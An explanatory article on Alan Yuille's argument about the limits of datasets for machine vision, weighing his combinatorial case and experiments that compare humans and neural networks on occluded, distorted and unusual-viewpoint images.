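# Alan Yuille on the robustness of human and machine vision

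## Yuille's argument that no dataset can cover the visual world

Alan Yuille is an English scientist who studies how people and machines see. He earned a doctorate in theoretical physics at Cambridge in 1981 and then turned to Bayesian theories of vision, which treat seeing as weighing the evidence in an image against prior knowledge of the world. Since 2016 he has been a professor of cognitive science and computer science at Johns Hopkins University.

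Much of Yuille's recent writing concerns deep networks, which are many-layered programs that learn from examples to turn an input, such as an image, into an output, such as an object's name. He mostly had in mind convolutional networks (CNNs), which apply the same small filters across the whole image and were the standard design for vision until about 2020. Yuille holds that people recognize objects from few examples, behind obstacles and in unfamiliar settings, and that deep networks often fail under these conditions. He doubts that more training images alone will close the gap. He has worked on deep networks himself as a co-author of DeepLab, which labels every pixel of an image with the kind of thing it belongs to.

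### Training and testing on one source

To train a network, researchers collect and label images, then set some aside for testing. The network starts with arbitrary weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. For each training image, a program compares the network's answer with the label, computes a penalty for the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to lower the average penalty. After many rounds, the researchers run the network on the test images and report its average score. In *Vision as Bayesian Inference*, a set of talk slides from about 2020, Yuille describes this procedure as "sophisticated regression", or fitting a very flexible curve to data.

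The images set aside for testing come from the same source as the training images, so a good score indicates how well an algorithm will do on more images of that kind. Yuille and Kersten (2026) point out in *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science* that algorithms generally do poorly on data from a significantly different source, which researchers call out-of-distribution. The cause can be as mundane as the background. In Caltech101, an early collection of labelled photographs, fish were the only objects with water behind them, so a program could score well on fish by detecting water.

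### The argument

In *Deep Nets* (2018), Yuille and Chenxi Liu, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins, turned this familiar worry into an argument about what data can do in principle. A short version for a wider audience, *Limitations of Deep Learning for Vision, and How We Might Fix Them*, appeared in the online magazine The Gradient in 2019, and an expanded journal version followed in 2021.

An object's appearance depends on viewpoint, light, material, occlusion (something in front hiding part of it) and context (everything else in the image). Each independent factor multiplies the number of possible images, and this growth is called the combinatorial explosion.

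A worked case makes the scale plain. Suppose a graphics program renders a picture of an object. Yuille, in *Deep Nets*, slides for a talk with the same title as the essay, lists 13 settings for such a program:

- four for the camera (two angles of view, tilt and distance)
- four for the lighting (number of lights, type, position and colour)
- one for texture and one for material
- three for layout (background, foreground, and position, which includes occlusion)

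With 1,000 values for each of the 13 settings, there are 1,000^13, or 10^39, different images. Yuille and Liu estimate that a person who takes in 30 images a second sees about 10^9 in a year. Seeing every image once would take 10^30 years, and the universe is a little over 10^10 years old.

The figure of 1,000 values per setting is a round number, and recognizing a cup doesn't require a thousand grades of tilt, but the conclusion about people barely depends on it. With ten values per setting there would still be 10^13 images, which would take a person ten thousand years to look at. The conclusion about machines is less secure, because the images vary in only thirteen settings, however finely each is graded. Yuille grants in the slides that deep networks "may be able to deal with this also", but he expects that a network would need many examples to learn the settings and might do worse than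 a program that separated shape, texture and lighting.

Yuille considers scenes with several objects the more serious problem, because the number of factors that can vary in them has no fixed limit. If an object can have any of M patches in front of it at any of N positions, one patch gives M × N images, and k patches give roughly (M × N)^k. With ten patches to choose from and a hundred positions, that is a thousand images for one patch, a million for two and a billion for three.

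Yuille concedes that most of the combinations hardly ever occur, so a finite dataset sampled at random from the world will mostly miss them, and their absence will hardly affect an average score. But he argues that "rare events can kill people", and gives the example of a baby sitting in the road, which driving datasets almost never include.

The argument does not apply to every task. In medical scans, organs appear in consistent positions (the pancreas is always close to the duodenum), and Yuille thinks a large enough dataset can be built for them, as it can for faces.

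Yuille and Liu doubt that networks can generalize far enough beyond a finite dataset to make up for what it leaves out. They base this doubt on a rough picture of how a CNN works, in which its filters form a "dictionary of templates". The lower layers store small local patterns of light and dark, the higher layers store larger patterns that tolerate changes of detail, and the top layers assign a name based on which templates match. Yuille's group found some evidence for this picture in networks trained to recognize vehicles, where recurring patterns of activity corresponded roughly to parts of the vehicles. Such a dictionary is quick to learn and holds an enormous variety of patterns. It lets a network handle images that fall between those it has seen but, on this view, not images that differ greatly from them.

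People can recognize a monkey holding a guitar and read letters in fonts they have never seen, even though a person sees practically none of the possible images in a lifetime. They must therefore rely on something other than having seen most possible images, and Yuille and Liu conclude that machines will need to do the same.

### Parts, grammars and causes

Their candidate is the compositional model, which explicitly represents an object as parts, subparts and the spatial relations among them. A grammar specifies how the parts may combine. They hope that a learner can acquire the parts and the grammar from limited data and then handle combinations it has never seen. In The Gradient they quote the mathematician Stuart Geman's remark that "the world is compositional or God exists", meaning that if the world were not compositional, God would have had to wire human intelligence by hand.

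To interpret an image with such a model is to look for the scene that would have produced it, a method with the name analysis by synthesis. Yuille and Kersten describe it as computer graphics run backwards and express it with Bayes' rule,

P(W|I) = P(I|W) P(W) / P(I),

where I is the image and W a possible state of the world. P(I|W), the likelihood, measures how well W would account for the image. P(W), the prior, measures how plausible W was to begin with. Both are necessary. A round outline could come from a ball, from a disc seen face-on or from several other shapes, and the likelihood cannot choose among them. The ball wins because it is a common sort of shape and looks round from nearly everywhere, whereas the disc has to be facing the viewer.

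Yuille and Liu illustrate the method with three toy worlds of letters, which Yuille and Kersten devised in 2006. In the simplest, the letters never overlap, so they are easy to read. The two harder worlds mix fonts and add bars and fragments that cover one another heavily. If a bar lies across the middle of a K, the visible parts are a broken upright and some loose diagonal ends, which match no letter. Detectors for single strokes still respond to these parts, and their combined responses suggest a K. The program then works downwards from the K to check where its ink should be. Some of that ink is missing from the image, but the bar covers exactly those places, so it "explains away" the gap, which then doesn't count against the K. If nothing had covered the gap, the missing ink would have made a K less likely.

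The hardest of the toy worlds is much like a CAPTCHA, the distorted text that websites use to tell people from programs. Yuille and Liu cite 2017 work by Dileep George and colleagues, in which a compositional model with both upward and downward steps read CAPTCHAs well and deep networks did much worse. The model did better partly because it learned the shape of a letter separately from its surface appearance. If a learner could use the same kind of separation to master each of the 13 graphics settings independently, it would have 13,000 values to learn about instead of 10^39 images.

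Sharing parts between objects also saves computation. Yuille and Mottaghi showed mathematically that, under some conditions, the time to search for an exponential number of objects that share parts grows only in proportion to the number of levels in the hierarchy. Under other conditions, sharing helps little on an ordinary serial computer but still helps on a parallel one.

In addition to parts, Yuille and Liu want causal models of the three-dimensional world and of how it gives rise to images. In their comparison of two theories of the planets, a deep network is like Ptolemy's theory, which predicted positions very accurately but needed a great deal of data to fit its many circles upon circles. Someone who knows Newton's laws can work out an orbit from far fewer observations, and can also predict what would happen if a stray planet entered the solar system, which Ptolemy's theory cannot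 do.

Yuille and Liu admit that compositional models had so far done less well than deep networks on the standard benchmarks. The models are hard to learn because learning them requires finding both the parts and the grammar, and researchers disagree even about what the grammar should look like. Realistic models of how images arise existed for little beyond faces, letters and regular textures. The letter worlds are also a rather easy test, since their designers wrote the grammar. Yuille and Liu themselves recall the vision scientist David Marr's complaint that early AI had limited itself by a poor choice of toy worlds.

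### Does the conclusion follow?

The weak step is the one from the number of images to the number of examples a learner needs. In the 2018 text Yuille and Liu appeal to learning theory here, and state that an exponentially large set of hypotheses calls for an exponential amount of data. That is too strong. Take the textbook case, in which a learner has a finite set H of candidate rules and picks one that fits every training example. To get an error rate below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

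n = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

examples. Because of the logarithm, 10^39 candidate rules are no great burden: with ε and δ both at one per cent, about 9,400 examples will do.

The number of possible images does not appear in the formula. It matters only for a learner that considers every possible way of labelling them. With 10^39 images and two labels, there are 2^(10^39) such rules. The logarithm of that number is close to 10^39, and if all the images are equally likely, the learner has to see most of them, which amounts to memorizing. The count therefore rules out memorizing, for machines and people alike. Whether it also rules out deep networks depends on how far their design and training narrow down the rules they settle on, which cannot be determined by counting images.

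Part of the argument survives this objection. The formula holds only when the test images come from the same source, in the same proportions, as the training images. A network with a one per cent error rate on ordinary driving could still fail on every image of a baby in the road. Yuille's case looks stronger when it rests on rare conditions and differences between training and test images than when it rests on the size of 10^39.

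The essay also contains evidence that networks do more than look things up. Researchers had reused features from a network trained on one large collection for other tasks with much less data, in one case going from face verification to estimating pain from faces. Networks already trained on many categories could also manage few-shot learning, in which they learn a new category from a handful of examples. Yuille and Liu suggest that templates might explain this too, because a child or a network that has learned enough objects may have the building blocks to describe a new one. But a network that recombines its templates is already partly compositional. Yuille answers that the parts inside a deep network are implicit and hard to interpret, and he wants explicit ones. This is a real difference in design, but it would take experiments to show how much it affects performance.

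The premise about humans has a similar gap. People prove that finite experience can be enough, given whatever evolution built in, but we cannot tell from their success which mechanism makes it enough. Their experience is also large. At 30 images a second, a four-year-old has seen something like four billion images, unlabeled and with much repetition, before learning a new animal from one picture.

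Other evidence does favour Yuille's account of people. Zhou, Feinman and Lake studied how people classify and generate invented "alien figures", and report that people learn new concepts efficiently by combining familiar parts, while popular vision models need more data and generalize less flexibly. In *The Brain's Second Look*, a doctoral thesis on the primate brain, Shi (2026) proposes that vision works by analysis by synthesis, with guesses about the scene feeding back to shape what the senses register. Yuille and Kersten point to pictures in which a misplaced dark patch, read as a shadow, makes an object seem to float. This illusion is hard to explain unless the viewer is trying to reconstruct the scene in three dimensions. They add that people reconstruct scenes approximately and only as needed. None of this rules out a machine that works differently and is just as reliable.

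Yuille and Liu do not claim to have ruled this out. They call this part of their essay more speculative, and they defend deep networks against critics who say the networks can never do some particular task. They think the complaint that networks are black boxes may prove temporary, and they point out that images can be constructed to fool any vision algorithm and that older algorithms are much easier to fool. They had also seen confident doubts about deep networks proved wrong. At a workshop Yuille co-organized in 2011, researchers disagreed enormously about the networks, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the CNN, correctly predicted that everyone would soon be using them. In his slides, Yuille calls it "an open issue" whether deep networks can deal with combinatorial complexity, and he thinks they will need explicit parts, three-dimensional geometry and a separation of shape from material and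 light. By 2026, he and Kersten allowed that a dataset may become large enough for some visual tasks.

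## Experiments that gave people and networks the same images

The most direct test of Yuille's contrast is to show people and networks the same difficult images and score both. Yuille and four co-authors did this for occlusion in *Robustness of Object Recognition under Extreme Occlusion in Humans and Computational Models* (Zhu, Tang et al., 2019), using photographs of vehicles with other objects pasted over them.

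### Vehicles behind animals and furniture

The vehicles were aeroplanes, bicycles, buses, cars and motorbikes. The networks trained on 4,049 photographs with nothing in front of the vehicle. Zhu and colleagues deliberately left occluded images out of the training, since no training set could include every way of covering an object. The 500 test images each had two to four real objects, such as animals or furniture, pasted at random positions over the vehicle. In 77% of the test images, these objects hid 60 to 80% of the vehicle.

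The three networks, AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet-18, were CNNs already trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. The researchers gave each a new final layer with five outputs, one per vehicle, and retrained its later layers.

The participants were 25 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They looked at each image for as long as they liked and typed the name of the object inside a red box. Nobody told them there were only five possible answers.

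| | Nothing in front | With occluders |
|---|---|---|
| People | not tested | 93.3% |
| VGG16 | 94.7% | 62.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 90.1% | 54.0% |
| AlexNet | 89.8% | 50.0% |
| AlexNet with memory network | 77.7% | 46.0% |
| Part-voting model | 92.9% | 67.0% |

The CNNs' accuracy fell by 32 to 40 percentage points but stayed above the 20% expected from guessing, so they were still getting some information from the visible fragments. The researchers did not test people on the uncovered vehicles because the task would have been too easy.

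### How large was the human lead?

The 93.3% figure overstates how well people did. They typed 785 different strings, which the researchers sorted by hand into the five categories. Of the 25,000 answers, the researchers dropped 300 because the images were too large for the models, and another 5,359 because the answer fitted none of the categories or more than one. The figure is the share of correct answers among the remaining 19,341. The networks had to pick a label for every image, however little of the vehicle was visible.

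If all 5,359 answers count as errors, the human score becomes 0.933 × 19,341 / 24,700, or about 73%. Zhu and colleagues do not report this figure, which is recalculated from their counts. People still score higher than every model, but their lead over the best one shrinks from 26 points to 6. This calculation underestimates people, because anyone who typed something vague would have had to choose one of five vehicles in the networks' version of the task. Pure guessing on those answers would bring the total to about 77%, so the human score on a like-for-like test is probably between 77% and 93%.

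Typing a free answer may not have lowered people's scores much. In *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition*, Kul and Wills (2026) found that people identified household objects photographed in unusual settings about as well when they named them freely as when they chose from a list. Networks did worse without a list unless the researchers had retrained them for the task. This suggests that the five fixed labels helped the CNNs more than they would have helped people, although Kul and Wills had removed images with occluded objects from their first experiment.

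Other differences favoured the people. The red box showed them where the target was and how far it extended. The networks saw no box, although the researchers scaled every image so that the target's shorter side measured 224 pixels. People also had time to learn the task. Twenty-five people gave 25,000 answers to 500 images, so on average each person saw each image twice, and many must have noticed that the box always held a vehicle.

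### Votes from parts

The part-voting model in the table is Zhu and colleagues' attempt to put compositionality to work. It has two stages.

The first stage detects parts such as wheels, pedals and licence plates. It groups recurring patterns of activity in a middle layer of a VGG network into subparts, the small pieces that make up a part. Each subpart then votes for the parts that usually lie at a certain distance and direction from it. A wheel with half its rim covered can still get enough votes from the other half to be detected. This stage produces a map for each part, with a confidence score at every position in the image.

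The second stage lays three grids over each map (4 × 4, 2 × 2 and a single cell, 21 cells in all) and keeps the highest score in each cell. A final layer weighs these scores to choose the vehicle. A licence plate low in the image, for example, counts heavily towards a bus. During training, the program discarded a random tenth of these scores each time so that the model would not depend on any one part.

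To train this model, the researchers needed photographs with the parts marked, 113 kinds in total, which the ordinary CNNs did not get. Two ablations, in which they swapped out one stage at a time, tested whether the extra labels explained the higher score:

- With Faster R-CNN, a standard object detector, in place of the first stage, accuracy under occlusion fell from 67.0% to 47.5%, even though the detector had learned from the same part labels.
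- With a second stage that registered which parts were present but not where they were, accuracy fell to 58.9%.

The two changes lowered scores on uncovered vehicles by only 1.7 and 3.0 points. The arrangement of the parts evidently matters most when some of them are missing, as Yuille would expect.

The full model beat VGG16, an ordinary network, by only 4.4 points, or about 22 images out of 500, and each score has a sampling error of around two points. Its mistakes were more like people's than the other models' mistakes were, but it got a third of the images wrong. The experiment gives stronger evidence that voting helps somewhat than that it explains what people do.

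### Why a memory for whole objects did not help

In *Recurrent computations for visual pattern completion*, Tang, Schrimpf and colleagues (2017) showed people pictures of animals, chairs, faces, fruits and vehicles with only random portions visible. People chose the right category 80% of the time when about 35% of the object was visible, and 59% of the time when about 10% was visible. Guessing would give 20%. They did much worse if a noise pattern replaced the image within a tenth of a second. Tang and colleagues took this as a sign that people need further processing after the first sweep of signals through the visual system. Recordings of brain activity also suggest this. *Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away* describes studies in which responses to occluded objects were delayed by 50 to 100 milliseconds.

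An ordinary CNN has only the first sweep. Tang and colleagues therefore added a Hopfield network, a kind of memory in which every unit connects to every other. They set the connections so that AlexNet's response to each whole object was a stable state. Starting from AlexNet's response to a partly visible object, the units update one another until they settle, ideally into the state for the complete object. This raised accuracy to 57%, significantly better than AlexNet alone. They did not conclude that one-pass networks can never recognize partly visible objects, since a fixed number of repeated steps can always be rewritten as extra layers.

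Zhu and colleagues rebuilt this memory network and confirmed that it helped with plain masks, raising accuracy from 40.9% to 46.8%. With real objects in front, it lowered accuracy slightly, from 48.6% to 46.0%, perhaps partly because of limited capacity. A Hopfield network can store about 0.15 patterns per unit, or roughly 600 for the 4,096 units here. The researchers stored 500, and near the limit such a network tends to settle into false memories.

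Their other explanation is that a cat in front of a car adds signals of its own, whereas a blank mask mostly takes signals away. Units that respond to fur become active, and the memory then starts to complete a pattern that is partly cat. To avoid this, a system has to attribute the fur to something other than the car, which is the "explaining away" that Yuille and Liu described for letters behind bars. People seem to benefit from knowing what is hiding an object. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, they did better when they could see a black shape in front of the object than when pieces of the object were missing.

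### Newer networks and real occlusion

In *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition*, Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024) objected that Zhu and colleagues had tested old networks on only five kinds of vehicle, with rather unlikely things in front of them. Their own broader test, IRUO, has 88,000 images of 23 kinds of object, taken from videos in which objects naturally passed in front of one another. As before, the networks trained only on unoccluded examples.

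Twenty people each classified 200 images from a subset of 552, and the researchers dropped the two who did worst. Participants used menus to choose from the same 23 categories as the networks.

| | Unoccluded | Up to half hidden | More than half hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.7% | 86.2% | 80.0% |
| Swin, best version | 94.0% | 83.7% | 77.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 69.6% | 58.7% |
| VGG16 | 75.5% | 67.4% | 55.4% |
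| CompositionalNet | 67.9% | 54.3% | 44.0% |

Swin is a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into small patches and learns which patches should influence one another, even when they are far apart. It came within three points of people at every level of occlusion. With 184 images per level, a gap of 2.8 points is about five images. VGG16 was 25 points behind people on the most occluded objects, but it was 19 points behind on the unoccluded ones, so most of its deficit on this test had little to do with occlusion.

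CompositionalNet, a hybrid that Yuille's group designed for occlusion, scored lowest of all the models whenever something covered part of the object, while the model that nearly matched people had no explicit parts. Kassaw and colleagues suggest that CompositionalNet could not handle the greater variety of objects and scenes.

People still did better with objects seen through something like a fence or leaves. In another test, five people and Swin did about equally well when a solid grey box hid most of the object. When grids or slanting lines hid the same amount, Swin fell behind, by about nine points at the highest level of occlusion. Swin's patch size is one likely cause. A large box covers whole patches, which the network can ignore, but thin lines obscure a little of nearly every patch. The test was small, with 250 human answers in each of its two parts, but the weakness matters in practice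 because cameras often capture objects through railings and branches.

The colour of the occluder also matters, but not in the same way for everyone. In *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion*, King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026) placed stripes over 80 photographs, always in the same places, and made them black, a colour from the object or a colour from the scene behind it. The 165 people included in the results saw a striped image and then a clear one, for 150 milliseconds each, and said whether the two showed the same kind of object. They were right 93.0% of the time without stripes, 87.4% with black stripes, 87.1% with object colours and 85.5% with scene colours. Of the two kinds of coloured stripes, only those in scene colours gave a reliably different result from black.

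The older CNNs showed the reverse pattern and did worst with black stripes. Two of the three transformers resembled people, though the effect was small, while Swin resembled the CNNs. The models had to choose among 1,000 labels, so their accuracy can't be compared with the human percentages, but the direction of the effect can. These results suggest that a network can nearly match people on occluded objects and still respond to occlusion differently.

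### Images unlike anything in training

Networks now train on billions of images from the web, many of them noisy or blurred, so good scores on such images no longer prove that a network can handle unfamiliar ones. This is a new form of Yuille's worry about datasets. To address it, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, invented six distortions that hardly ever occur on the web. They turned some images into mosaics of tiny photographs or bundles of bent vertical lines. To others they added a digital glitch effect, a checkerboard of light and dark squares, or a clutter of stickers or geometric shapes.

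Nineteen people saw each image for 2.5 seconds in a laboratory and chose among 16 categories. Li and colleagues also tested 58 models. Because some of the models were old, they compared the best model with the best person for each distortion. The two performed about equally well on the mosaic, glitch and vertical-line images, although people did better on the most severe vertical lines. The best model did much better on the other three distortions.

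Two of those three, stickers and geometric shapes, are forms of occlusion, on which Zhu and colleagues had found that people did much better than networks. The result is hard to reconcile with a strong version of Yuille and Liu's argument, in which networks cannot go far beyond their training images. But it does not show that the networks recognize objects the way people do. Li and colleagues think it very likely that the models also used the background, which would help when stickers hide the object.

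To compare mistakes as well as scores, researchers use a measure called error consistency,

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where agreement means that both observers are right or both are wrong about the same image. Two observers who are each right 80% of the time would agree on 68% of images by chance. If they actually agree on 84%, κ is 0.5. In LAION-C, κ between people and models ranged from 0 to 0.4, about the same as for older models. Accuracy had improved a great deal without the errors becoming more human.

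Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, ranked 65 distortion conditions from an existing set of images by how much each lowered human accuracy, so that they could compare errors on images of similar difficulty. People agreed with one another about which images were hard more than any model agreed with them. Models trained on images and text together came closest overall. On moderately difficult images, however, when a person and a model were both wrong, several models chose the same wrong label almost as often as a second person did. The paper's abstract and introduction contradict each other on whether CNNs or transformers are more human-like on the harder images, so the paper doesn't settle that question.

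### Children and the amount of experience

Adults have had decades to learn what things look like, so children are a better test of Yuille's claim that people need few examples. Ayzenberg and Lourenco (2024), in *Fast and robust visual recognition in young children*, tested 128 children aged three to five. Each child saw an outline drawing for 100 to 300 milliseconds, with distracting patterns before and after it, then chose which of two objects it showed. The outlines were complete, distorted or missing pieces. Four- and five-year-olds did better than chance in every condition at every speed. Three-year-olds did so with complete outlines, but only at certain speeds with distorted or incomplete ones.

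To help the models, the researchers trained six kinds of classifier on each network's responses to photographs of the objects, using up to 300 images, and kept the best result. Even so, the models mostly matched only the youngest children, and only at the fastest speeds or when pieces were missing. They rarely matched the four- and five-year-olds. Networks with feedback connections generally did better than similar ones without, and varied training images also helped.

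*Fast and Robust Visual Object Recognition in Young Children* appeared as a full journal article in Science Advances in July 2025. According to Temple University's *New research reveals superior visual perception in humans compared with AI* (2025), the only models that beat the children had more visual experience than a human could ever have.

How far this supports Yuille depends on how one counts experience. At 30 images per waking second, a four-year-old has seen about two billion. That is far more than the 14 million in the larger training set that Ayzenberg and Lourenco mention, though the child's images are mostly repetitive and unlabelled. Children have also seen plenty of line drawings in picture books, while the classifiers learned from photographs. Since the children already knew the objects, the study provides little evidence about how many examples anyone needs to learn a new one.

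Even with these reservations, the claim about experience has held up better than the claim about occlusion. By 2024 a network could nearly match people on partly hidden objects, at least when the occluder was solid, and by 2025 the best networks equaled or beat people on several kinds of very strange image. No network in these studies performed that well with only a child's experience.

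## Tests of networks alone, with human ability assumed

Much of the evidence Yuille cites comes from experiments with no human participants. Researchers alter an image in a way they expect people to handle easily, such as adding an object or moving the camera, and check whether a network's answer changes. If they change only one thing, the test can show what the network depends on, but without human results it cannot show how much better people are. There is little doubt that people can handle such changes when the object is large and plainly visible, but the assumption is less safe for heavy occlusion, odd viewpoints and unusual poses.

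### A guitar in the jungle

Yuille and Liu illustrate the effect of context with a photograph of a monkey in the jungle. When researchers pasted a guitar in front of the monkey, a deep network labelled the monkey a human and the guitar a bird. The network also labelled the monkey a human when they pasted in a motorbike or a bicycle, and it mistook the bicycle's handlebar for a bird.

Their explanation is that the network had learned which things occur together. In its training photographs, whatever holds a guitar is usually a person, and a smallish object near a monkey in the jungle is more likely to be a bird than a guitar. Training rewards using these regularities because they improve the score on ordinary photographs, but they cause errors when the combination is new. In The Gradient, Yuille and Liu give another example from early collections of captioned photographs in which giraffes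 appeared only near trees. Programs trained on these collections failed to mention a giraffe in a picture without trees, even when it was the most prominent object.

They consider this a more serious problem than the better-known adversarial attacks, in which an imperceptible change to the pixels makes a network classify a king penguin as a chihuahua. Researchers had at least partial defences against those attacks, such as adding the altered images to the training set, but no training set can include every context in which a monkey might appear.

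The three monkey pictures are illustrations, too few to establish how often a pasted object misleads a network. They also mix two effects, since the guitar hides part of the monkey as well as changing its surroundings. The mistake about the guitar is better evidence that context affects the network, because nothing covered the guitar. Yuille and Liu cite a 2016 study by Ullman and colleagues, which suggests that people can interpret a fragment of an image without its surroundings as long as the fragment is above a critical size. That supports the idea that people can do without context, but it does not show that misleading context never affects them.

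### One sofa from many angles

Qiu and Yuille (2016) tested the effect of viewpoint in a more controlled way. *UnrealCV* presented software that lets a program control the camera, lighting and materials in worlds built with a video-game engine. To demonstrate it, they moved a camera around a virtual living room, always pointing it at the same sofa from 2 to 2.9 metres away, and ran the Faster R-CNN detector on the images.

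They scored the detector by average precision. A detector draws boxes around possible sofas and gives each box a confidence. The boxes are then ranked from most to least confident. At each step down the ranking, precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of the real sofas found so far. Average precision is the precision averaged over the range of recall. A detector scores 1 if it finds every sofa and ranks all the correct boxes above any false ones. Missed sofas and confident false alarms lower the score.

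With the camera 30 degrees above the horizontal, the detector scored a perfect 1.0 from two of the five directions tested. From one of those directions, raising the camera to 60 degrees cut the score to 0.1. The average score over the directions from which the sofa was visible was 0.68 with the camera level, 0.84 at 30 degrees and 0.29 at 60 degrees. From one side, however, the detector did better at 60 degrees (0.65) than with the camera level (0.32).

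The artificial look of the images can't be the whole explanation, because the detector scored perfectly on the same rendered sofa from some angles. Qiu and Yuille suggest that the training photographs favoured certain viewpoints. This is plausible, since few people photograph a sofa from near the ceiling, but Qiu and Yuille did not count the viewpoints in the training set. They trained the detector on PASCAL, although the later essays name ImageNet, which is nearly a hundred times larger. A smaller collection probably contains fewer unusual angles.

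The comparison covers human ability in one sentence, which states that people can easily detect the sofa from every viewpoint. Few readers would dispute that for a sofa in full view. But the test used only one sofa, one room and one detector, so it demonstrates the method well but gives a poor estimate of how sensitive networks in general are to viewpoint.

### Learning from a handful of examples

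Yuille's claim that people need few examples also depends on the network's earlier training. In few-shot learning, researchers take a network already trained on many categories and use its internal responses to describe new images. To teach it a new category, they record its responses to a few examples, then give each later image the label of the examples it most resembles. One version, the Siamese network, applies the same weights to two images and learns to give similar outputs when both show the same kind of object. Yuille and Liu mention one that learned similarity from one collection of objects and could then sort the objects in another.

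The same approach helped with larger tasks. PASCAL was apparently too small to train a deep network to detect objects from scratch, but researchers succeeded by starting from the weights of a network trained on ImageNet.

Yuille and Liu compare this with childhood. Children at first learn more slowly than other young animals, then much faster at critical periods, perhaps once they have enough building blocks. They therefore say that people can learn from small numbers of examples "above a critical age", which limits the claim to people with years of visual experience. An adult who learns to recognize an okapi from one picture already knows about legs, stripes and long necks, so the fair comparison is with a network that has also had long training. How much experience each needs to reach that stage is a separate question, and the study of young children described above suggests that people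 need less.

### A network with an explicit model of parts

If networks fail because they lack explicit parts, adding parts should help. Kortylewski, Liu and colleagues tested this in *Combining Compositional Models and Deep Networks For Robust Object Classification under Occlusion* (2019), using a hybrid model from Yuille's group. A VGG-16 network classifies the image first, and if its confidence is 0.6 or less, a compositional model classifies it instead.

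To build the compositional model, the researchers grouped the network's internal responses into 600 recurring patterns, many of which resembled parts such as wheels, even though nobody had marked the parts by hand. For each kind of vehicle, the model stores four maps of how likely each part is to appear at each position. It uses several maps because a car's wheels appear in different places when the car is seen from the front than from the side.

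The model also allows for the possibility that something else is in the way. At each position it compares two explanations of the parts detected there and keeps the better one:

score = Σ max( log[0.7 × P(parts | vehicle)], log[0.3 × P(parts | clutter)] )

The sum runs over all positions, and 0.7 is a fixed guess at the chance that the vehicle is visible at each one. The second option is a simple form of explaining away, in which a dog in front of a wheel is no longer strong evidence against the object being a car.

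The researchers trained the hybrid on unoccluded images only and then tested it on vehicles with other objects pasted over them.

| Share of vehicle hidden | VGG-16 | Hybrid | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | 98.3% | 100% |
| 20–40% | 87.9% | 94.4% | 100% |
| 40–60% | 66.3% | 91.4% | 100% |
| 60–80% | 42.7% | 87.2% | 98.3% |

The human scores come from only five people, who made 920 classifications across all the experiments, and are not broken down by type of occluder. They were not near 100% on every task. A partly covered handwritten digit leaves less to recognize than a partly covered bus, and when noise, textures or white boxes covered 60 to 80% of a digit, people got 64% right, compared with 41 to 44% for the hybrid and 17 to 24% for VGG-16.

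In another experiment, which bears directly on Yuille's argument about data, they trained a VGG-16 on digits partly covered by patches, always on the right half. The network then read 97% of digits correctly when the patch was on the right, but only 72 to 76% when it was on the left. Training on occluded digits had taught the network to cope with occlusion mainly in the places where it had seen it.

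These gains were large in 2019, but they have not carried over to broader tests. In the 23-category comparison described earlier, a hybrid from Yuille's group came last under occlusion, behind ordinary networks.

### Changing one factor in real photographs

Tests with rendered sofas and pasted guitars do not show whether networks also fail on natural images, so Yuille's group built *OOD-CV* (2021), a collection of real photographs sorted by how they differ from the training images. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a later benchmark, describes *OOD-CV* as covering ten kinds of object and five kinds of difference. An extended version, *OOD-CV-v2* (2023), lists six: shape, pose, texture, context, weather and occlusion.

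Models did significantly worse at naming objects, locating them and estimating their pose when one of these factors changed. Some results suggested that networks with a built-in three-dimensional representation of objects performed better on unfamiliar shapes and poses, as Yuille would predict.

Real photographs are harder to control than rendered images. *CNS-Bench* trained a network on the OOD-CV training images and compared its accuracy on real bad-weather photographs with its accuracy on images with artificially added weather. The network did worse on the real photographs, which suggests that they also differed from the training images in ways other than weather, and that weather was therefore only part of the reason accuracy fell on them.

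### Questions about three-dimensional scenes

By 2024 the leading systems were vision-language models, which respond in words to questions about images. *3DSRBench* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which Yuille co-authored, tested whether such models understand how a scene is arranged in space. It contains 2,100 questions about ordinary photographs, covering the height, location and orientation of objects and the relations between several objects. One question asks whether a laptop or a statue is higher in a photograph taken from above, where position in the picture is misleading. Another asks whether a bottle is to the left or right of a man from the man's point of view.

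The researchers repeated each question with the answers in different orders and gave credit only when every response was correct. They also mirrored the images to cancel out people's habits, such as usually holding tools in the right hand. A guesser who stuck to one answer per question would score 45.8%.

This time people also answered the questions, and those who had not helped write them scored 95.7%. GPT-4o scored 44.2%, slightly below the consistent guesser, and the best proprietary model, Qwen-VL-Max, scored 52.0%. SpatialReasoner, a specialized model also from Yuille's group, computes explicit three-dimensional information and scored 60.3%.

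Another 672 questions tested the effect of viewpoint, the problem raised earlier by the sofa. They showed rendered rooms, each seen once from a normal standing position and once from an unusual angle, such as near the floor. GPT-4o's score fell from 51.2% to 44.3%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 59.9% to 49.5%. (The paper reports Gemini's relative drop as 32.2%, but its scores give about 17%.) Ma and colleagues again assume the human result, remarking that people can answer without difficulty from both angles.

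They concluded that more data and computation bring diminishing returns on such questions, and that models need explicit three-dimensional representations. Later results have weakened the first conclusion more than the second. *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 60.3% on 3DSRBench, 16 points above GPT-4o and equal to the specialized model. The paper's scoring may have been more lenient, since it lists chance as 45.8%. GPT-5's improvement was also uneven. It could tell which of two objects was closer to the camera 83% of the time, but it scored only 40% on questions about left and right from an object's point of view, where chance was 50%.

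Sun, Cui and colleagues (2026) provide some of the best evidence for the second part in *Disentangling 3D Modeling from Spatial Reasoning*. Their system first finds the objects a question mentions and estimates their positions, sizes and orientations. It writes these out as text, and a language model answers from that text alone. This scored 67.6% on 3DSRBench, compared with 53.7% for the vision-language model it was built from. It also beat HiSpatial, a model trained on two billion spatial questions, although Sun and colleagues used only 330,000. The comparison somewhat favors their system, because it relies on existing networks for measuring depth and outlining objects, which had long training of their own.

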